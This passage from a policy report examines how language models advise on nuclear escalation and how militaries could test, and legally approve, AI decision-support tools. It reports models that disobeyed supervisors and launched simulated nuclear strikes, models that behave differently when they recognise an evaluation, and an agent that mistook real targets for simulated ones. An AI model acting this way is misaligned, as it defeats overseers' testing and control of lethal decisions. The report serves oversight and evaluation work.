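The country being advised changed the answers more than alarming language did. Averaged across the eight models, 31% of recommendations were nuclear when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference for the other five.

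Some of the gap between countries may reflect their actual policies. States such as Pakistan threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some models mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences bias. The 2025 benchmark found that models were more likely to advise the United States and Britain to threaten or use force than to advise China, India or Russia to do so. Both results can be true, since the benchmark measures willingness to use force in general and the other result counts only nuclear options.

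In a newer experiment, how often a model chose to strike varied with the nationality of the civilians it would kill, which real policy cannot easily explain. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models to lead an invented country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The only way to stop the attack was to hit a missile battery in a crowded district, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American. It struck 13 times when they were French, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian.

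Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States in an otherwise identical scenario. This was one scenario on a personal blog. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern, and the other companies' models struck most of the time whatever the victims' nationality. But the difference between 0 and 27 out of 32 is far too large to be due to chance. American planners who used Sonnet 5.5 to play the Chinese side might conclude that China would hold back, even though the result would only be evidence about the model.

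Language can matter as much as nationality. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the final move of a ten-round game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians. Each model made the choice 30 times in each of four languages, in three versions of the game where its side was losing, level or winning.

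When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When it was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and never in Japanese. Telling the model which language to reason in had the larger effect. With English instructions throughout, it launched in 93% of the winning games when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. (The instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40% to 93%.)

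In Japanese, the model often wrote about moral consequences and millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with these themes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro did not launch in Japanese, its main stated reason was that a launch was unnecessary.

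### One model, four results

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to hold the model constant and see what the set-up does.

| Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---:|
| One question about a crisis, with five possible answers | Under 2% of answers |
| A game of up to 40 turns with no deadline | 17% of games |
| A game that ends after 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
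| One final move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

The rows use different units, and a whole game gives a model many more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. Even allowing for this, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use depends on what it could gain or lose and what its instructions tell it to prioritize. Models also differ from one another, but their rates can only be compared meaningfully within the same set-up. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when it was level or winning, while GPT-5.2 always did, but Opus launched in 90% of runs when it was losing.

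### Comparison with people

Only one of these experiments had people and models play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a two-move confrontation between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the rest, how the models differed from the experts varied by model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to give the team's decision. The simulated players did not behave according to the different backgrounds and preferences they were given.

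This study found that models can be significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Payne cites it as showing that they were. It tested models from 2024 or earlier. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players to compare with the models. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but that record can't replace the comparison, because no president has faced a crisis that awarded territory for escalating.

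Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say that a game between language models provides data about language models but very little about how people would behave. They are not surprised that models escalate, given what the models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely appear in that training data.

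This explanation is plausible, and Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar, but nobody has tested it by training a model on more writing about compromise. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause is still unknown. The referee might be part of the cause. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) warns of "escalation-through-adjudication", which can arise when a model also decides what happens after each move, so that its wording becomes the simulated reality.

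### Does the model think it is a game?

A model that treats a crisis as fiction may choose a dramatic ending that it would not recommend to a real government. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. Touchent instead presented the choice as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore measure how often the models chose to launch in what they were told was a game.

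Newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports an effect of this kind, and AISI found that newer Claude models more often remarked that they were being tested. Test results could be falsely reassuring if models behave better when they recognise a test, or could exaggerate bad behaviour if models treat tests as games.

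A model that cannot tell a game from reality is a hazard. In AISI's cybersecurity incident, for example, Claude Mythos 5 mistook real targets for simulated ones. A staff officer might describe a real border clash in the terms and format of a wargame, with colours for the two sides and a numbered list of options, which could lead the model to treat the clash as a game.

### Judging advice without an answer key

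Escalation is sometimes the right advice. A firm threat can stop a war that hesitation would have encouraged, so a model that never recommended force would be a bad adviser. Jensen and colleagues deliberately offer no correct answers and say that even experts disagree sharply. Researchers can still check whether a recommendation stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as repeating the question or reordering the options. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) sets out to measure models against legal limits on the conduct of war, which are also open to argument, but less so than whether a threat is wise.

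The researchers emphasise that giving advice is different from making the decision. A president could ignore an alarming recommendation. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

This lowers the risk of a direct order from a machine, but advice can do harm even when leaders don't follow it exactly. Rivera and colleagues expect that busy leaders might come to approve recommendations with little thought, and the experiments on automation bias support this. If a model never suggests a concession, as in Payne's games, withdrawal may not be among the options a leader sees.

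The distinction between recommending an action and taking it also disappears if a government gives the model power to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some of 12 models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the danger.

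### Using the results in a deployment decision

Governments should not choose a model on its published benchmark score alone, because the system a headquarters would use has its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that these can change its behaviour. Officials should use the published results to choose what to vary in their own tests. They can ask the same question repeatedly, swap the countries' names, add or remove a deadline, and translate the prompt into the languages their staff and allies use.

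If such changes often switch the advice between conventional and nuclear force, the government has good reason not to let the software rank its options in a crisis. It could still use the model for other work. Panda and Reddie suggest using it to write scenarios, analyse the notes from human wargames and help people think through an adversary's likely responses. Matlin would go further and require a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit, before any wargame that relies on language models can inform policy or crisis response. He would use open-ended games to find failures in AI advisers.

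None of these tests can estimate how likely a model is to cause a war, because that also depends on how often leaders consult it, what they do with its answers and how a rival reacts, which the tests don't measure. The tests are much better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. A single unprovoked nuclear recommendation in a realistic test proves that the system can make one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched no strikes in 30 Japanese runs of the game it was already winning, but its true strike rate in those conditions could still be several per cent.

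## Testing the whole system before it is used

Testing a language model alone leaves out the staff, data feeds and procedures around it. An agency can test all of these together, in stages, before anyone relies on the software. It first writes down what the tool is for and where staff may not use it. It then looks on paper for ways the tool could cause harm, tests the model, and tests trained operators using the model under time pressure. Next come wargames with human players, followed by a trial in which the tool runs alongside the existing staff but has no authority. The early stages are cheap, and the agency can use their results to decide what to look for in the expensive ones.

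### Setting the limits of use

CSET recommends that commanders decide the time, place and context in which their staff may use a decision support system. A purpose such as "supports targeting" is too vague to test. A more useful definition might state that the tool proposes missile launchers and armoured vehicles in one named region, using satellite images no more than 24 hours old. The definition would also limit use to analysts who have passed an exam on the tool, and exclude buildings and anything within 20 kilometres of a neutral country.

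Testers can turn each of these limits into a test. They know which region's images to collect and can check what the tool does with a 25-hour-old image. Limits matter even more for flexible software, which CSET warns can confuse operators and lead to misuse. For example, a chatbot that an agency bought to summarise reports will also answer a question about whether to attack.

Before it sees any results, the agency should also decide what error rate it will accept. Otherwise, officials who want the tool may accept whatever rate it achieved.

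### A hazard analysis of a targeting tool

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). In many older methods, analysts start by asking which part might break. Analysts using STPA start from the harm and look for commands, or missing commands, that could lead to it. They do this because a system can cause a loss even when every component works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out.

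*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft that unfolds its legs while it is still descending. The legs vibrate, and the computer receives a signal that the craft has touched down. The computer switches off the thrusters, and the craft crashes even though no part had broken.

To apply STPA to a tool that recommends targets, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent:

- **L1:** Civilians or friendly troops die in a mistaken strike.
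- **L2:** A strike leads another government to enter or widen the war.
- **L3:** An enemy attack succeeds although the headquarters could have prevented it.

They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment:

- **H1:** The headquarters has approved a protected or misidentified site as a target (L1, L2).
- **H2:** The headquarters has approved a target without considering how another government would interpret the strike (L2).
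- **H3:** An urgent and genuine threat is missing from the target list (L3).

The handbook keeps possible causes of a hazard, such as a tired analyst or an old image, out of this list because naming one too early makes it easy to overlook others. H3 prevents analysts from making the tool look safe by having it recommend almost nothing.

Analysts turn a hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For H1, the constraint is that the headquarters must not approve protected or misidentified sites. Analysts can add a second constraint that if the headquarters does approve such a site, staff must discover the mistake and cancel the strike in time.

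The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The commander controls the forces that strike, the reviewer controls which targets reach the commander, and the tool controls what the reviewer sees. Each needs accurate feedback to keep its picture of the world correct. One of the handbook's examples of a wrong picture is a controller who thinks an aircraft is descending when it is climbing. The crew of the *Vincennes* made this mistake.

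For each command, analysts then consider whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The tool does not withdraw a site after an analyst marks it as a school (H1) | The analyst's note is in a database that the tool does not read | A note of protected status in any agency's records must block approval |
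| Wrong circumstances | The tool recommends a communications centre that also serves nuclear forces (H2) | Its training rewarded only tactical value | A named senior official must review any site that may have a nuclear role |
| Too late | The tool recommends a mobile launcher after it has moved (H3) | Urgent images wait behind routine ones | Urgent recommendations must reach a reviewer within a set time |
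| Wrong order | A reviewer approves a strike before the estimate of civilian harm reflects a change of munition (H1) | The screen still shows the old estimate | A change of munition must cancel any earlier approval |
| Too long | Approval for a vehicle stays valid after the staff lose track of it (H1) | Approvals have no expiry time | Approval must lapse unless recent evidence confirms the target |

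Analysts also look for correct commands that fail to take effect. For example, a reviewer might reject a target while the artillery's computer keeps an earlier approval.

Testers can base a test on each constraint. For the constraint in the first row, they could mark 50 sites as schools in one agency's database and count how many are still on the target list an hour later. Any that remain would show the kind of weakness that officials described in their accounts of the strike on the school in Minab.

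*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. STPA considers worst cases, so it does not estimate how likely each one is. *RL-STPA* (2026) adds that STPA's steps correspond clearly to the parts of traditional systems but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. An analyst can read the rule that would cause a bad recommendation in hand-written software, but with a learned model can only suggest causes and ask testers to look for them.

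### What each part of TEVV establishes

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) assess a tool in different ways. As FAS uses the terms, testing examines what a system does under specified conditions. It might show that the targeting tool finds 88 of 100 launchers. Evaluation compares this result with a criterion, such as a requirement to find at least 85.

Verification checks whether developers built the tool to its specification, which might require every recommendation to display the date of its newest image. Validation checks whether the tool suits its real purpose. The tool could find 88 of 100 launchers in a test, display every date correctly and still fail validation, because the test launchers were all parked in the open and the enemy hides its launchers in barns.

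A test can be precise and still measure the wrong thing, which researchers call a lack of construct validity. For example, FAS points out that a model's high score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, does not show that it can practise law. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that the number of benchmarking studies involving language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but argues that the military needs many more tests designed for its own uses.

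### Ordinary, degraded and hostile inputs

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the Pentagon should test AI under realistic conditions. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and share a third with testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves. It shares no examples with the others, includes unfamiliar conditions and may include false inputs. If developers could see it, they might adjust the model until it did well on those examples without getting better at the job.

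Testers can learn more by changing one thing at a time. They could show the tool 200 ordinary scenes, then repeat them separately with cloud, with one data feed missing, with a six-hour delay and with decoys. If the tool finds 90% of launchers normally but only 60% without the feed, the agency knows how much losing the feed would reduce detection. If the tool's stated confidence does not fall too, operators will not notice that it is missing more launchers.

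The manual also requires testing models against data poisoning and attempts to deceive them, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI to later editions. The Pentagon's guidance is therefore more useful for image recognition than for the language models that summarise intelligence. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) writes that universities and companies test language models less rigorously than military testing requires.

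The Pentagon is trying to fill some of these gaps. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, announced that it would overhaul its testing policy and manuals. In March 2026, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also asked companies to propose software that could run the same tests on any supplier's AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the software should simulate failing networks, carry out automated attacks and resist attempts to game the tests. This was a request for proposals, so it doesn't show that the government could already run such tests.

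### How much a clean record proves

The 2025 guidebook states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and can shift with small changes in input. Testers have to work with samples, which can easily miss rare failures.

Suppose a tool has the same chance *p* of making a serious error on every recommendation, and the errors are independent. Its chance of making none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

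(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, or 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations.

| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors at that rate, with 1,000 recommendations a day |
|---:|---:|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 100 a day |
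| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 100 days |

The true error rate may be far below the bound, but the trials cannot show that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without an error, and someone has to check every output. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example, who together handled 1,000 recommendations a day, would need 300 days. If they found a single error, they would need about 474,000 trials in total to reach the same bound.

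A tool that meets the agency's requirement can also fail a test this strict. If it makes an average of one error in 100,000 recommendations, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without an error. To have a 74% chance of passing, its error rate would have to be a tenth of what the agency allows.

Repeating a test many times does not help much if the trials resemble one another. In DASH-2, the Air Force exercise described earlier, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Defense Department. If a tool misinterprets a problem, the same mistake may appear in all of its 300 or so solutions. Even a tool that solved all 20 problems could still fail on up to 14% of new ones.

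Hazard analysis can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose it indicates that the most serious errors can occur only when a protected site is near the target, which is true of one recommendation in 100. If testers concentrate on these cases, 3,000 trials without a serious error put the error rate in such cases below 0.1%. The rate across all recommendations is then below 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Testers would need 297,000 more trials to establish the same limit by sampling from all recommendations. But the result is wrong if serious errors also occur in other cases, so testers still need a random sample of ordinary cases.

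### Operators and the model against the clock

A test of the model alone cannot show whether its users will catch its errors, so the Pentagon's request for testing software calls for comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that evaluators must determine whether the team gets better results than either one alone.

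The U.S. Air Force reports that in its recent DASH-3 exercise, AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. It also reports that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's plans. These results are impressive, but they compare the best software with typical human performance. A tactically valid plan can also escalate a conflict, as the cruise missile strike in Bosnia did.

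Breaking Defense (2026) quotes an Air Force article in which the officer in charge says his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3. Breaking Defense contrasts this with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. How reassuring the result is depends on how many plans the team checked. If the team found no hallucinations in 100 independent plans, the true rate could still be 3%.

An agency could test how well analysts work with an AI tool by giving the same cases to analysts alone, to the tool alone and to analysts with the tool. It would plant errors and repeat the test at the pace it expects in war. Suppose analysts alone get 80% of cases right and the tool alone gets 90%. Together they get 92% right with ten minutes per case, but only 86% with two minutes. At the faster pace, adding human review makes the results less accurate than using the tool alone. The agency could slow the flow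 of recommendations or have reviewers concentrate on the most harmful kinds of error.

Under the 2024 manual, testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only available measure of workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys are a poor way to find misplaced trust, because operators cannot report errors they did not notice.

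In a report, Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended testing in repeated cycles with continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### Wargames with human players

FAS recommends wargames because misinterpretation and pressure to act arise when people respond to one another, which testing the software alone cannot reproduce. The earlier survey ship example would suit such a game. One team sees software that labels the ship a minelayer, while the other, in a separate room, sees only that its ship has fallen silent and a radar has gone blank.

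The organisers would run the game several times with the software and several times without. They would record when the first team began to doubt the label, whom it consulted and what each team thought the other wanted. If players escalate more often with the software, that difference is more informative than one dramatic game.

A wargame can include only what its designers and players think of. If none of the designers realises that jamming the ship could also disable a radar, the second team will never face that combination. Letting players propose their own actions helps, as does asking outsiders to plant faults the designers do not know about. Computer simulations can cover many more situations, but a simulated enemy still behaves as its programmers expect. DOT&E accepts that testers cannot feasibly run live tests of every combat scenario, and wants them to keep checking simulations against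 physical tests.

Wargames are also too slow and expensive to run often enough to measure a small risk. If 12 independent games all ended peacefully, the chance of war in such a game could still be as high as 22%. They are more useful for discovering how a crisis might develop, so that officials can change a procedure or add a safeguard.

### A parallel trial without authority

In a parallel trial, staff work as usual while the tool processes the same live data. The tool's recommendations go into a sealed log, and nobody acts on them. Investigators later compare them with the staff's results. The trial exposes the tool to late reports, missing images and conflicting records that a prepared test may leave out.

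Investigators should check every case where the staff and the tool disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. They can also estimate how much both missed. Suppose they confirm that the tool found 90 launchers and the staff found 80, with 72 on both lists. The tool found 72 of the staff's 80, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all launchers, there were 100 in total. The two lists contain 98 different launchers, so about two are on neither list.

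This estimate assumes that the tool and the staff miss launchers for unrelated reasons. If the same camouflage hides launchers from both, they missed more than estimated, and comparing the lists will not reveal this.

A parallel trial is least informative about events that rarely happen. If a warning tool makes one assessment a day and raises no false alarm in a peaceful year, its false alarm rate is probably below 0.8% in similar conditions. But a year without attacks provides no evidence about whether the tool would detect one. The trial also cannot show how staff would behave once they depended on the tool, or how an enemy would try to deceive it.

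### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models behave differently when they are being evaluated, which FAS calls a growing phenomenon. This matters mainly for language models and agents. An agent might stay within its limits in a test but exceed them in real use. More tests of the same kind would then only increase the agency's misplaced confidence.

Suppose an agent passes 300 trials but recognises 270 of them as tests. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions is about 10% instead of 1%. Testers usually cannot tell which 30 trials these are. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

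Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by using real reports and the software that staff use, and by removing obvious clues such as invented country names. A parallel trial also helps because its data are real. An agent might still notice that its messages never reach anyone. FAS warns that methods for measuring such behaviour are still developing and that the results need careful interpretation.

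The agency should therefore also limit what the agent can do. If the agent has no means of sending an order to a weapon, it cannot send one, whether or not it recognised the test. Engineers can check this restriction without relying on the agent's good behaviour.

### Retesting after changes

A test result applies to the version the agency tested. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires adopting leading new models within 30 days of release. In that time, the 20 reviewers could check 30,000 recommendations. If they found no errors, that would be enough to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1 in 10,000. They would have no time left for wargames or a long parallel trial.

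Even a small change to a system can affect its performance. In one case from DASH-2, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A mistaken adjustment could presumably lower that share just as much.

An update can raise a system's test score and still introduce new faults. If the old version gets 950 of 1,000 stored cases right and the new one gets 960, the update may have corrected 40 errors and introduced 30 new ones. Testers should list every case where the answer changed. They also need fresh cases, because developers may gradually fit the model to the old ones.

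Under the 2024 manual, program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the military starts using a system. Testers must help detect changes in incoming data and support returning to an earlier version. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also proposes that the Pentagon run its own tests after buying a system, instead of relying on suppliers.

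The amount of retesting can depend on the change. A new source of maps calls for checks on the data and a sample of recommendations. A new model calls for the full set of model tests and another test with operators. Moving the tool to a new region calls for new images and a new hazard analysis. During retesting, the agency can keep using the old version and run the new one in parallel.

An update that makes a model more capable also needs tests, because the model may now be able to do things its safeguards were not designed to prevent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the constraint that the system must detect when a model's abilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards can handle, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

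Refusing all updates would avoid some of this work, but the agency would keep the old version's faults while the enemy changed its tactics. CSET therefore recommends certifying units regularly. An update may be too urgent for full testing, for example if the enemy finds a paint pattern that hides its launchers from the software. The agency could then use the new version only to search for those launchers, have two people independently check each result, and keep the old version for everything else until the tests are complete.

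## Who approves deployment in the United States

Suppose tests show that a targeting tool misses one in four of the schools that analysts have marked as protected. The finding blocks deployment if a rule forbids using the tool until developers fix the fault. It may only delay deployment while testers repeat the test, or lead to conditions, such as a ban on using the tool in cities. It can also have no effect, if the responsible official reads the result and goes ahead.

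The outcome depends heavily on whether the test is set by law, directive or guidance. A law binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it. A directive binds it until the defense secretary changes the text or a senior official grants a waiver, and guidance only advises. It also matters what happens when nobody decides, because some rules keep a tool out of use until an official approves it, while others let it stay in use until an official objects.

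### The directive on autonomous weapons

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. According to the Department of War's summary, the weapon must have performed appropriately under realistic conditions, and its design must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

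Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Coverage depends partly on whether the software is built into a weapon. A missile system that prioritises targets for its operator counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, but separate software that sends the same ranking to the same operator does not count as a weapon. Classifying Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon would still not require the three officials to review it, because the directive exempts such weapons from their review.

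Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that one person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement that relies on AI to generate targets, lawyers review the software as a means of warfare, and operators carefully review each target at every stage. The last requirement would need a cap on the number of recommendations. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example had 9.6 minutes for each recommendation, so reviewing each one three times would leave 3.2 minutes per review.

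NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon's position that operators and their commanders, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This makes them responsible for a strike, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for giving the operator a tool that fails to identify schools.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the dangers of a rapid revision, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The deadline passed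 on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. The order refers broadly to "AI systems", so the revision could cover decision support, but it doesn't have to.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

For a time, other rules did cover decision support. In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security alongside National Security Memorandum 25. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test under realistic conditions and keep monitoring, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

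The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework existed because the Biden memorandum called for it, so on a plain reading the framework is no longer in force.

NSPM-11 still provides for testing. "Assurance" is one of its four pillars, and it requires "rigorous" measures to make AI systems reliable and secure. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, and other officials 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. That policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", which leaves officials free not to copy them. The civilian rules require an agency to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet minimum safeguards. If the new policy includes the same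 requirement, a failed check could once again take a system out of use.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service. Kane and Chaudhry object more practically that the memorandum puts no office in charge of assurance and provides no money for it. Their objection is slightly too strong, because the memorandum does assign the job of writing test methods, though it gives nobody the specific job of refusing a system that fails the tests.

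### A board that can waive tests

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had already changed its approach in January. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, lists testing, certification and security authorisations among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where these slow experiments and fielding. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. On a plain reading, this includes requirements in the Pentagon's own directives and test manuals.

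*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that the board turns oversight from a baseline requirement into an exception open to negotiation. Managers can still run every test described earlier, but if the board can waive a test, a failed result can block deployment only with the board's consent.

The strategy's public text sets no time limit on these waivers and does not require the board to publish its reasons. NSPM-11 is stricter about suppliers. An agency needs a waiver to keep working with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policy. The waiver lasts at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Following a similar rule for waived tests would take very little time.

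The 30-day target for new models requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to arrange deliveries so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It does not require a headquarters to use a new model for targeting by then. Staff could use the model to summarise logistics reports while testers assess whether it is suitable for more dangerous work.

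The incentives discourage managers from delaying deployment to test a system. CDAO ranks AI projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. A manager who holds a model back for two months of tests will have less use to report. The strategy has no separate measure for errors caught during those tests.

### What Congress has required

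Congress can give tests more force by requiring them in statute, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to oversee and assess the Pentagon's AI models. The team must develop a standard assessment, but had not yet done so when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo, which recommends paying for more testing in the meantime. Courtney's guide for Pentagon programme managers, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, treats the team as a binding requirement that managers must meet alongside the 30-day target.

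A requirement to assess a model does not by itself forbid its use if it does badly. Similarly, older law on major weapons generally stops a programme from entering full-rate production until operational testing is complete, but does not require a good result. Software has no equivalent production stage to delay, and one update can reach every user overnight.

Congress may soon change some of this. The 8 December 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which was not yet law, includes a section on deputy directors of operational testing, whose posts Hegseth had eliminated, and another on an alternative testing route for selected programmes.

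### Fewer people to do the checking

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the operational testing office, to cut its staff and stop work not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list that year. The office's staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

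According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. It also removed 90 programmes from its list because they had been cancelled, merged or judged to no longer need oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian employee rose from about 1.6 to about 2.8, with 83 programmes left for 30 employees. The workload of the people who assess weapons was higher than these ratios suggest, because the staff counts include administrative staff.

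Hegseth said the office had duplicated other work, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing later partly recovered. GAO relied on staff members' fears and did not count faulty weapons, so its report cannot show how much damage the cuts have done. The report also concerns weapon programmes, and a decision support tool that an agency buys as ordinary software may never be on the list.

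The office meant to make the Pentagon's AI trustworthy is smaller still, with three of its ten authorised posts filled as of February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that same month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October. That would be 126 per employee, although the office sets policy and leaves most of the checking to the armed services and agencies that use the tools.

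The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials complained to GAO that the Marine Corps could not use the Pentagon's responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much military AI runs. They also said the Air Force had found that suppliers would not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms.

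GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI project each. Four had not identified their project's operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ten projects were hand-picked, so they cannot represent all 378. The survey ended in August 2025, five months before the new strategy, so the strategy did not cause these gaps. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

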